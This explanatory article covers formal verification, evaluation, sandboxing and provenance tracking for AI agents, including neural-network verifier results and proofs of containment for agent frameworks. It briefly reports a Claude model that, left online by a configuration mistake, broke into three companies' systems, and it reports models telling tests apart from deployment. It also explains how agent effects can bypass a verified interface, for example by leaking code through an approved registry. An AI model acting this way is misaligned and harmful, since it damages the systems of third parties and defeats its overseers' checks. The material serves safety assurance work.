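# Formal verification, evaluation, sandboxing and provenance tracking: what each can establish about advanced AI systems, and what they establish together

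## The four methods and the kinds of claim they support

Formal verification, evaluation, sandboxing and provenance tracking are four ways of gathering evidence about how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves. Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by a machine, that a system obeys a stated rule. In an evaluation, people give the system tasks or prompts and score what it does. A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program can reach and records what the program does there. Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a model, a piece of data, a test result or an action. All four began outside AI. Chip designers routinely use machine-checked proof, and ordinary software has long run in sandboxes.

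AI systems need such evidence more than most software does, because nobody can work out what they will do by reading their code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) compares the field with mature safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold. According to the report, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. The four methods partly fill this gap, but they support different kinds of claim, and each claim applies to a system in use only under an assumption that the method does not check.

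### Models, agents and the software around them

A *model* is a trained neural network, in effect a very large arithmetic function. Its architecture (how its parts connect) and its weights (numbers, often billions of them) determine what it computes. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs score well on some objective. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. In an older sense, a model is a description of some real thing in equations or logic, for which "mathematical model" is the unambiguous name.

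On its own, a model only turns inputs into outputs, typically text into text. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, so that its outputs cause actions such as running code or sending data. The software that connects them is the *agent framework*. It passes the task to the model and reads the reply. If the reply requests a tool, the framework runs it and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. Because the framework is ordinary software written in a conventional programming language, established techniques for proving things about programs apply to it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a property of a small framework named PocketFlow without assuming any limits on what the model inside it may request.

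Any proof needs a *specification*, a precise statement of the property a system must have, written so that a machine can check it. "The program opens network connections only to addresses on this list" is close to a specification, while "Keep our code confidential" is too vague to be one. A system can meet its specification and still fail to do what its owner needs, because the specification left something out. Engineers therefore separate verification from validation. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety, phrases verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?"

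Even a correct proof of the right specification rests on things that the proof does not check. Together these make up the *trusted base*: everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold. Moon and Varshney spell theirs out. It contains:

- the policy they chose to enforce;
- the relations that tie their abstract description of the software to the concrete one;
- the assumption that every real outside effect corresponds to an event in the description;
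- the proof checker and its compiler;
- a short piece of code that hands the model's requests over.

The list does not include the model or its training. A reader who doubts the guarantee can use such a list to find exactly what to check, and a guarantee without one is hard to assess.

### A coding agent with access to private code

Suppose a software company gives an agent routine maintenance work. The agent reads the company's private source code, edits files, builds the program, and downloads the third-party packages that the code depends on from a registry on the public internet. The company wants to be able to claim that *private code never reaches an unapproved outside address*.

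Cutting the agent off from the network would make the claim easy to defend, but then the agent could not fetch packages. A build runs code that came with the packages, so some attempts to open a connection may come from programs that neither the company nor the model wrote. The *boundary* is the set of points at which the agent's actions can affect anything outside its sandbox. For this agent, it includes more than the tools the framework offers the model.

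The claim also needs more precise wording. A machine can check whether an address is on the approved list, but "private code" is much harder to define. A copied file surely counts, and a paraphrase of an algorithm or a summary of what a module does might count as well. Moon and Varshney distinguish properties that software can enforce at the boundary, such as the absence of unauthorised network traffic, from properties that depend on the meaning of content, such as truthfulness, which their method does not cover. The company can avoid the question of meaning by adopting a stricter rule that no data of any kind goes to any address off the list. If that rule holds, and the approved addresses do not pass the data on to anyone else, the original claim follows under any definition of private code. The assumption about the approved addresses then becomes part of the trusted base.

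### Four forms of claim

**Proof.** *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes three inputs and returns yes or no. The inputs are a mathematical model *S* of the system, a mathematical model *E* of its environment, and a property *Φ*. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, an execution in which the system violates *Φ*. A "yes" means that *Φ* holds in every behaviour that *S* and *E* together allow, including those nobody thought to test. Verifiers often let *E* include more than can really happen so that a "yes" still holds for the real environment, though a "no" may then be a false alarm. For an agent, the verifier can include the AI model in *E* and let it request anything.

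A proof establishes that no case covered by a mathematical model breaks a rule. It applies to the deployed system only if *S* and *E* leave out nothing that could break *Φ*. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the interface that the proof describes. If a build script opened its own connection, bypassing the framework, the theorem would still be true but would not cover that connection.

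**Evaluation.** An evaluation produces a count of *k* failures in *n* trials, such as none in 1,000. The count itself describes only those runs. The company wants to know the harm rate, which is the probability *p* that one trial yields the harmful behaviour. The fraction *k*/*n* is an estimate of *p*, and statistical methods can measure how good an estimate it is. But *p* is specific to a particular model, test procedure and scoring rule, and no number of trials can show that it equals the rate in everyday use. To conclude that, the evaluator has to assume that the trials resemble everyday use in every respect that affects the behaviour, and that the scoring catches the failures that occur.

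There are reasons to doubt that test conditions resemble deployment. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment. Tests also miss behaviour because of ordinary gaps in coverage. Song and colleagues cite a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. They conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Even a modest claim from testing has to identify what was tested. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a claim that an evaluation shows an agent catching over-privilege, meaning permissions wider than a task needs. The minimum evidence for that claim includes the name of the evaluated object, the tool version and a comparison with a trivial baseline. Even this evidence does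 not establish that the result transfers to a new deployment.

**Sandboxing** supports the claim that a program's effects stay inside a limit whatever the program does. Like a proof, this claim covers all of the program's behaviours, but it rests on a mechanism that blocks the forbidden ones, usually in the operating system or in a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual computers on one machine. The claim applies to the deployed system only if the mechanism works and is configured as described, and either condition can fail. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, from September 2026, mentions a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A set-up mistake had left Claude connected to the internet during some tests, without the testers realising, and it broke into the systems of three companies. As an example of a flawed mechanism,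 Moon and Varshney point to Copy Fail, a bug in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that let a program gain extra privileges and had been there for nearly a decade.

Proof can partly support this assumption. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. A sandbox on such a kernel would still need to be configured correctly, and most production sandboxes run on kernels with no such proof.

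**Provenance.** A provenance claim is that an object is the same one someone examined. The usual tool is a *commitment*, a short cryptographic value that fixes a larger object, such as a model's weights, without revealing it. If an evaluator publishes a commitment to the weights she tested, a later user can in principle check that the weights in service match. An *attestation* is a signed statement by hardware or software about which code or model it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a design in which a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs runs inside a protected area of a processor. For each reply, the processor platform signs a document that identifies the program and contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the input and the reply. The document shows the user that the reply came from a run under that screening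 program, but not that the program screens well.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of records of agent activity, makes the same separation for logs. An attested log can show that nobody altered its entries afterwards, but not that the entries were correct in the first place. Any provenance claim assumes that the person or system making the record was able to make it truthfully, with sound hardware and uncompromised signing keys, and that the record covers the events that matter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attestation as a claim that others can use without taking the issuer's word for it. They must still trust the maker of the chip or the holder of the key. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls for checking a record's completeness against a second record that the agent does not write. This method cannot check events that no second record covers.

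Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the set of adversarial scenarios each covers. Tests rank lowest, followed by guarantees over an assumed distribution of inputs, then universal proof. Sandboxing ranks with tests because it comes without a proof. The ranking is sound as a measure of coverage, but it leaves out the chance that a guarantee's assumptions fail. If the company's build scripts can bypass the framework, a universal theorem about the framework may protect the company's code less than a few hundred tests of the whole installation, including the bypass. Moon and Varshney recommend layering a sandbox beneath the verified framework for roughly this reason. Provenance falls outside the ranking because it supports claims about an object's identity, not its behaviour. It allows evidence about one object to count as evidence about another.

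For the coding agent, a proof could establish that the framework never carries out a request to contact an address off the approved list, whatever the model outputs. An evaluation could measure how often the agent tries to send code elsewhere, in ordinary work and when deliberately provoked. A sandbox could block connections that bypass the framework, including those opened by build scripts. Provenance records could show that the model, framework and address list in use are the ones the proof and tests covered.

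### Verified AI and the Singapore Consensus

The idea of applying proof to AI as a general programme took shape before today's agents existed. Seshia and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in June 2016. They defined verified AI as the goal of building systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" against mathematical requirements. They saw five obstacles:

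- describing an environment as messy as city traffic;
- writing the specification;
- describing a system that learns;
- finding algorithms that scale;
- designing systems that are correct by construction.

Their answer to the problem of specification has lasted well. Nobody can formally define what counts as a camera system recognising a pedestrian, so they proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This requirement doesn't refer to any learned component. Similarly, the coding agent's rule about approved addresses restricts what leaves the machine without defining good behaviour for the model. The car is harder to verify because a proof about distances on a road also needs a mathematical model of the physical world.

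The *Singapore Consensus* (Song et al.) came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It sorts research into assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. Assessment includes audit techniques and secure evaluation infrastructure, which should ideally prevent the evaluator from directly accessing the model's weights and the developer from knowing which tests the evaluator runs. Formal verification falls under development, while containment and provenance fall under control. The document also mentions safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, which can combine several kinds of evidence.

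The *Singapore Consensus* says formal verification can provide "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and names AI-written code, the software around a model and containment measures as things one might prove correct. It also says that current models and methods do not permit strong assurances of this kind about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable ones. Moon and Varshney's proof, a year later, does not change that judgement, because it covers the framework and works because it requires nothing of the model.

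## Proving properties of a neural network

Some researchers try to prove properties of the neural network itself, rather than the software around it. A network verifier takes a network with fixed weights, a region of inputs, and a property that the output should have for every input in that region. For a classifier of road signs, the region might be every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the property that "stop sign" keeps the highest score. In Seshia and colleagues' terms, the network is *S*, the region is *E* and the output property is *Φ*.

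### Carrying bounds through the layers

A typical network works in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, most commonly ReLU(*z*), the larger of *z* and 0. A verifier can start from the range of each input, work out a range for every neuron in the first layer, then do the same for each later layer through to the output. This method, called *bound propagation*, is a form of abstract interpretation, which *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes as a theory of sound approximation for checking programs without running them.

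Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and the output *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). This is the absolute value of *x*, so the true maximum of *y* is 1. Suppose the claim to prove is *y* ≤ 1.5. Interval bounds go as follows:

1. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each ReLU output therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum *y* lies between 0 and 2.

Since 2 is more than 1.5, the attempt fails, although the claim is true. The calculation adds two maxima that cannot occur together, because ReLU(*x*) reaches 1 only at *x* = 1 and ReLU(−*x*) reaches 1 only at *x* = −1.

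Splitting the region at *x* = 0 fixes this. For *x* from 0 to 1, ReLU(−*x*) is exactly 0, and for *x* from −1 to 0, ReLU(*x*) is exactly 0, so *y* is at most 1 in both cases. The two cases cover the whole region, which proves the claim.

Interval bounds are *sound*, meaning they never certify a false claim, because the range they give for a neuron always contains every value the neuron can take. A *complete* method settles every claim, given enough time, by either proving it or producing a counterexample. Interval bounds are incomplete, and when a sound but incomplete method fails to prove a claim, the claim may still be true.

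Splitting can make a method complete. A ReLU neuron is either on, with its output equal to its input, or off, with an output of 0. Once the verifier has fixed one of these states for every neuron, the network is a linear function on that part of the region, and standard methods find its exact maximum. The difficulty is that *n* neurons have 2^*n* combinations of states.

A larger version of the example adds up *n* copies of the network, each with its own input between −1 and 1. The true maximum of the sum is *n*, but interval bounds give 2*n*. Splitting one input at 0 lowers the bound by 1, so to prove that the sum is at most *n*, the verifier has to split every input on every branch, which makes 2^*n* cases. With 50 inputs, that is more than a thousand trillion cases.

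Better bounds can avoid much of this work. A *zonotope* records how each quantity depends on shared variables, so that opposite effects can cancel. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) always lies between *x*/2 and *x*/2 + 1/2, and ReLU(−*x*) lies between −*x*/2 and −*x*/2 + 1/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, the terms in *x* cancel, and it can conclude without splitting that *y* lies between 0 and 1. The 50-input version also takes a single pass.

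Zonotopes can also give loose bounds. Suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) in two separate neurons and subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but the zonotope allows any value from −1/2 to 1/2 because it gives each neuron an independent error term. Splitting the range of *x* at 0 removes the error.

Leading verifiers therefore alternate between the two techniques, which is called *branch-and-bound*. They compute the tightest bounds that are practical to compute, stop wherever those bounds prove the property, and split only the remaining cases. A neuron whose input range is entirely positive or entirely negative is *stable* and needs no split. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes *constrained zonotopes*, which add linear constraints to tighten the approximation. The verifier can also use these constraints to split a function into parts.

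### Why no method is fast on every network

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and proved in the same paper that it is NP-complete to decide exactly whether a ReLU network violates the property for any input in the region. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. Finding a counterexample, or showing that none exists, is as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

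3-SAT, one member of that family, is the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three terms. A neuron can represent a clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*" can be represented by ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)), which equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Further neurons can penalise inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that can answer every question about such networks can therefore solve 3-SAT.

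One test set in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, consists of such puzzles. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it contained 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables, and that four tools solved all 100. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. The difficulty depends on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes. Another test set in the competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network into an equivalent one with fewer stable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

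### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The 2026 competition compared thirteen tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Its main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, an input region, an output property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

That percentage depends heavily on the mix. Nearly a third of the instances came from one set of small sentence classifiers, all of which the winner solved. On everything else its share was 91%, and it varied widely between sets, as these results show:

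| Test set | Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | Rules for advice over ranges of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| NN4Sys | Database and video-streaming components | 33,000 to 37 million | Limits on error; larger input gives larger output | 194 of 194 |
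| CIFAR-100 | Image classifier | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class under small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| ViT | Small vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class under small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 | Image classifier | 138 million | Same class when one pixel, several or all change | 18 of 18 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance. Other sets in the competition involved checking whether a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable, or whether predicted settings for a power grid stay within physical limits.

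Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled every instance for a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those instances changed only a single pixel. It settled only 61.5% of instances for the ViT networks, which are transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own approximation. The ViT networks were already simplified, with two or three layers, and their accuracy on ordinary images was only about 60%. However, the set's designers had removed the images that a basic method could verify, so 61.5% understates how well the tool would do on a random sample.

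The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer (ViT) instances. This is weak evidence of a breakthrough because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues caution that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

A method can be sound on paper while its implementation is not. The competition's organisers awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, and eight of the thirteen tools lost points for wrong answers. The winner gave one wrong answer, NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum gave 58. Agate gave 955, partly because a late bug garbled its counterexamples. For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and some false proofs may have gone unnoticed.

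Arithmetic is a further source of error. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while computers round at every step, so an input very near the limit can satisfy a property in one program and violate it in another. The trusted base of a network proof therefore includes the verifier's code and the assumption that its arithmetic matches the deployed network's. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output a proof with each positive answer. A simpler program could then check the proof, and users would no longer need to trust the whole verifier.

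### Proofs built from an account of how a model works

General-purpose verifiers don't use information about why a network behaves well. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement, could supply that information. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues used it to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers they had trained to output the largest number in a short list.

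A brute-force proof for such a model runs it on every possible list, which takes *v*^*k* runs for lists of length *k* with *v* possible numbers. Gross and colleagues shortened the proofs by using their account of the mechanism to replace many of those runs with a general argument. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter ones. They also identified an obstacle to extending this method to larger models. The parts of the weights that the account leaves unexplained contribute small errors with no visible structure, and the worst-case allowances for those errors add up.

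Later work on larger models has proved narrower claims. Interpretability researchers often train a second, sparser network to imitate one layer of a model, then look for human-understandable features in that network instead of the model itself. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verifiers to bound how far the sparser network can differ from the real layer when someone replaces words with synonyms. They mainly studied GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

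The researchers could certify bounds for every layer, but the later layers were much less faithful, and attacks confirmed that the loose bounds were not just a weakness of the verifier. Training one stand-in with verification in mind cut its certified error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its twenty most active features were guaranteed to survive the synonyms. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

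Each of these proofs covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they used examples to estimate the set of values that reaches each layer instead of computing it layer by layer from the input. A proof that GPT-2 as a whole is robust would need that computation.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks final outputs for GPT-2 and for BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters. To do so, it enlarges its computed bounds by a safety factor. A factor of 2.0 left no unsound results in 450 checks, but at one perturbation size it verified only 40% of cases, compared with 54% for a factor of 1.5. Unsound results show up only when a search finds a counterexample, so the 450 checks are test evidence that the method is sound rather than a proof.

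### Bounds on what a language model will write

For each prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A useful claim is therefore about probability, for example that a reply to a given prompt contains a private email address less than 1% of the time. Sampling many replies gives an estimate of that probability with a confidence interval. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on it that hold with certainty.

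The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The quantity of interest, *P*, is the total probability of all replies that pass a stated check. Wadhwa and colleagues call this check an *oracle*. It can be any program that reads a complete reply and always gives the same yes-or-no answer for that reply, such as a search for a forbidden string.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies, starting from the empty reply. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished branch and runs the model once to get the probability of every continuation. When a reply is complete, the oracle checks it. Suppose that replies with a total probability of 0.55 have passed so far, replies with 0.25 have failed, and 0.20 remains unexplored. Then *P* is at least 0.55, if all the unexplored replies fail, and at most 0.75, if they all pass. If the user requires a pass probability of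 0.9, BEAVER can stop here and certify the prompt as risky.

BEAVER works on much larger models than layer-by-layer bounds do, because it runs the model on one actual prompt and adds up the probabilities instead of approximating the network. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, BEAVER certified that a prompt was risky in up to 7.6 times as many cases as a sampling-based verifier did.

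Certifying that a prompt is safe is harder than showing that it is risky. If the required pass probability is 0.99, BEAVER can show that a prompt is risky by finding failing replies whose probabilities add up to just over 0.01, but to certify safety it must find passing replies whose probabilities add up to 0.99. Long replies can vary in so many ways that no feasible search would find enough of them. BEAVER is therefore best suited to short replies, or to exposing models that fail fairly often.

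Its guarantee also covers only a single prompt. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sample them from a distribution, which makes the result statistical again. They found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky, across all the tasks and models.

### Computing cost and missing definitions

The first of two obstacles to extending these results to a proof that a frontier model is safe is the amount of computation required. Researchers cannot yet compute bounds over whole regions of input through all of GPT-2, and they can compute exact bounds on output probabilities for models with up to 70 billion parameters only one prompt at a time.

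Developers can make verification easier by training networks for it, but this has limits. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and still ran out of time on 5% of them. One network classified 57% of ordinary images correctly, but its answers were provably robust to the larger of two pixel changes on only 35%.

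Faster provers could reduce this obstacle a good deal. Because the problem is NP-complete, no method can be fast on every network unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. But the networks people train may be easier than the worst case, as ACAS Xu turned out to be. AI may also help people write provers faster. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances with no recorded wrong answers, and its makers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool.

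The other obstacle is that nobody has a formal predicate for properties such as "harmful" or "honest", meaning a rule that a machine can apply to any output to decide whether it has the property. Image verification mostly avoids this problem because it requires the label to stay the same when pixels change slightly, which can be checked without defining a stop sign. For text, even "a small change" is hard to define. For safeNLP, researchers generated paraphrases of sentences, converted them all to lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around each group. A proof covers every point in the box, but another sentence with the same meaning can fall outside it, and some points inside may not correspond to any sentence.

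Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and their guarantees are relative to the oracle the user chooses. If that oracle is a language model that judges the replies, BEAVER gives exact bounds on how often the judge approves. The judge then becomes part of the trusted base, and the certificate does not account for any kind of harmful reply the judge misses.

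Faster proving does not help with a property that has no definition. For the software company's coding agent, a prover with unlimited speed could check every input the model can accept and establish how likely the model is to request a connection to an unapproved address. It could not establish that the model's summaries never give away private code, because no one has yet defined what counts as giving it away.

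## Proving properties of the software around a model

Proofs about a model's outputs are difficult because they require a lot of computation and because necessary definitions are missing. A proof about the agent framework, the software that turns those outputs into actions, avoids both problems. It shows that the software never carries out a forbidden action, whatever the model outputs. Moon and Varshney published such a proof in May 2026 and call the method *containment verification*.

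### A model that can request anything

The framework first translates the model's text into a *typed action*, a value from a fixed set such as "read this file" or "call this tool with these arguments". Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the model as a procedure with no body. The verifier can use only the type of the procedure's result, so it must allow for every action in the set at every step. Verification researchers call this a *havoc* assumption. The proof therefore covers helpful, confused and adversarial models, and it stays valid when a developer swaps in a more capable one.

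The proof describes the framework as a machine that moves in steps. Each step begins in a state *s*, which might include a list of approved tools and a count of the steps so far. The model supplies an action *a*. The framework then produces a *boundary event* *e*, its effect on the outside world, and ends in a new state *s′*. If the framework rejects the action, *e* is a "no effect" event.

A safety rule Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is true or false of each step. "At most three payments a day" fits this form if the state includes a count of payments. A forbidden request breaks such a rule only if the framework carries it out.

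Moon and Varshney work with two descriptions of the framework, a short abstract one and a detailed one close to the running code. They show that the abstract machine obeys the rule for every possible sequence of actions, and then that the detailed machine never does anything the abstract one could not. The name for this relation is *refinement*. It relies on a pairing *R* between abstract states and the detailed states they represent, and a pairing *Q* between abstract and detailed events. Three conditions have to hold:

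1. *R* pairs the two starting states.
2. If *R* pairs the current states and the detailed machine takes a step on action *a*, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action so that *Q* pairs the two events and *R* pairs the two new states.
3. Whenever an abstract step obeys the abstract rule, the detailed step that matches it obeys the detailed rule.

The soundness theorem states that under these conditions the detailed machine obeys its rule at every step, whatever actions the model chooses. Any run of the detailed machine starts in a state that has an abstract partner, by condition 1. Condition 2 gives an abstract step that matches the first detailed step and ends in a partner of the new detailed state, so the condition applies again to the next step. Repeating this builds an abstract run with exactly the same actions. The abstract machine obeys its rule on every sequence of actions,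 so by condition 3 the detailed machine obeys its rule too.

None of this reasoning is specific to AI. The hard part is finding the pairings for a real piece of software and proving condition 2 for every kind of action it accepts.

### What the PocketFlow proof covers

PocketFlow is a framework of about 100 lines, in which a programmer builds an agent by joining small units of work into a graph. Moon and Varshney gave it a menu of four kinds of action and proved three properties of every run:

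- each file it reads lies inside a designated folder;
- each tool it calls is on an approved list;
- the number of steps stays within a limit.

The Dafny compiler then translated the verified version into Python. When Moon and Varshney fed this Python program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. The test was worth running because the proof covers only the detailed description, not the running Python, simultaneous processes, timing or hardware.

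AI wrote most of the specification and the proof. In a seven-phase pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rule, the descriptions and the proof. An AI that can see the code may write a rule that only restates what the code does, which would hold even if the program were unsafe. The rule-writing step therefore received only the interface and a fixed template of properties, not the implementation.

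Every specification also had to pass three automatic checks. It had to be well-formed Dafny. Verification had to fail when the pipeline removed the substance of the proof, because a specification that passes without it requires nothing. Finally, verification had to fail when an AI planted a plausible error in the proof.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline twice on each of two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. For each agent, the rule was written with access to the code in one run and without it in the other. All four runs passed every check. Dafny verified each path through the agents in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

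Even so, part of one specification restricted nothing. The retrieval agent kept a list of documents it had read, but the template had no field for such a list, and the closest match was its field for tool calls. Without access to the code, the AI treated each document as a tool call, so the approved list still restricted which documents the agent could read. When the AI had access, it left the tool-call field unused because of the mismatch. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were ever recorded.

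The checks missed this because they test the main body of the proof but not whether each part of the rule ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose adding a check for that. Four runs are too few to show how often AI-written specifications have this flaw, but they show that a specification can pass all three checks and still leave an effect unrestricted.

### The coding agent's address rule

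The PocketFlow proof has no rule about network traffic, but the method extends easily to the software company's agent. Let the state include a list *L* of approved addresses, and add an action that asks the framework to send a message *m* to an address *d*. The rule has two parts:

- if the event in a step sends anything to an address *d*, then *d* is in *L*;
- *L* is the same after the step as before it.

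Without the second part, an agent that could edit the list might approve an address in one step and contact it in the next, and both steps would obey the rule. The framework looks up *d* before it opens a connection. If *d* is in *L*, the event is permitted, and if not, the framework produces a "no effect" event. Neither case changes *L*, which completes the proof for this action.

The proof holds for every message *m*, including one that contains the company's source code. A search request to the package registry could include a page of that code in the search text, and the request would still satisfy the rule because the registry is an approved address. The company's claim that private code never reaches an unapproved address then depends on what the registry does with the text, and public registries exist to publish what people upload.

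The company can narrow the set of actions available to the agent. The framework could let the agent ask only for "version *v* of package *p*", with both values from a fixed list, and compose the request itself instead of sending any message the agent writes. The agent could then influence only which packages it fetches and when. Moon and Varshney make the general point that a narrow interface gives a strong guarantee, while an interface that offers a general command line guarantees little more than the command line itself does.

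The alternative is to label data from private files and restrict where labelled data can go. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that supports such rules. For one policy, a language model wrote a proof that secret data never enters the agent's context in a run of any length, and the proof assistant Lean checked the proof.

A policy can restrict only what the events record. If they record the address but not the message, no policy can restrict the message. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which replayed recorded agent runs against formal policies, reports that the value of this checking depends as much on what the record contains as on what the policy language can express.

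Proofs about the framework can't establish that the agent is truthful, for a related reason. Suppose the agent tells its user "All tests pass". The framework handles this message the same way whether or not the tests passed. For this particular claim, a developer can have the framework run the tests, store the result in its state and attach the stored result to the message, then prove that the attached result matches the stored one. But no variable in the framework's state records whether a summary is misleading or an explanation is fair.

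The address rule also does not require the agent to get any work done, so a framework that rejected every action would satisfy it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that a correctly enforced policy can exclude safe actions as well as leave safety gaps.

### Effects that bypass the interface

The theorem applies to the deployed agent only if every outside effect goes through the interface in the proof, an assumption called effect exclusivity. A build script that opens its own connections breaks this assumption, because only a single call to an approved tool goes through the framework. Similar gaps can occur inside the framework. If its network library follows redirects automatically, one approved request can lead to a connection somewhere else, so the description has to treat each connection, rather than each request, as an event.

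The company could restore the assumption by cutting the build process off from the network and making it fetch packages through the framework. The operating system would have to enforce the cut, so the guarantee would then depend on the operating system and its configuration.

Restricting access to credentials is another way to close off bypasses. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes that only the component that carries out actions should hold the passwords and keys they need. Any action that needs a key must then go through that component, and the paper concludes from this that its activity record is complete. This works well for a payment system or a private database, but it would not stop the build script from contacting a public server that accepts anonymous connections.

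Other verified systems for agents come with similar lists of what their proofs do not cover. The theorems in *L3M* (2026), a framework verified in Lean, cover which files and network hosts an agent can reach, but the result on admitting plugins does not establish what an arbitrary plugin does. *Agenra* (2026) describes a verified component that decides which tool calls to authorise. The component checks that a human approval exists and that the agent has not already used it, but not whether the reviewer was right to approve.

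Boundaries of this kind do fail. Anthropic reports that its engineers have put more effort into containment (limits on what an agent can do) than into other protections for its agent products, and that many of the most surprising security failures were in containment. A proof would remove some sources of failure. Dafny rejects a refinement proof that fails to check, but it cannot detect an effect that the description omits.

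### seL4, a verified kernel

A company that relies on its operating system for isolation could in principle also ask for a proof of that isolation. The leading example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls which memory and communication channels each program can use. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that its C code implements a formal specification of everything the kernel does.

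They used refinement, as Moon and Varshney later did, with an intermediate description between the abstract specification and the code. The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to *Proof Statistics* from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The proof was 200,000 lines long.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into work specific to seL4. Most of the work was on *invariants*, facts about the kernel's data that hold before and after every operation, such as "every reference in use points to an object of the right type". The proof needed more than 150 of them.

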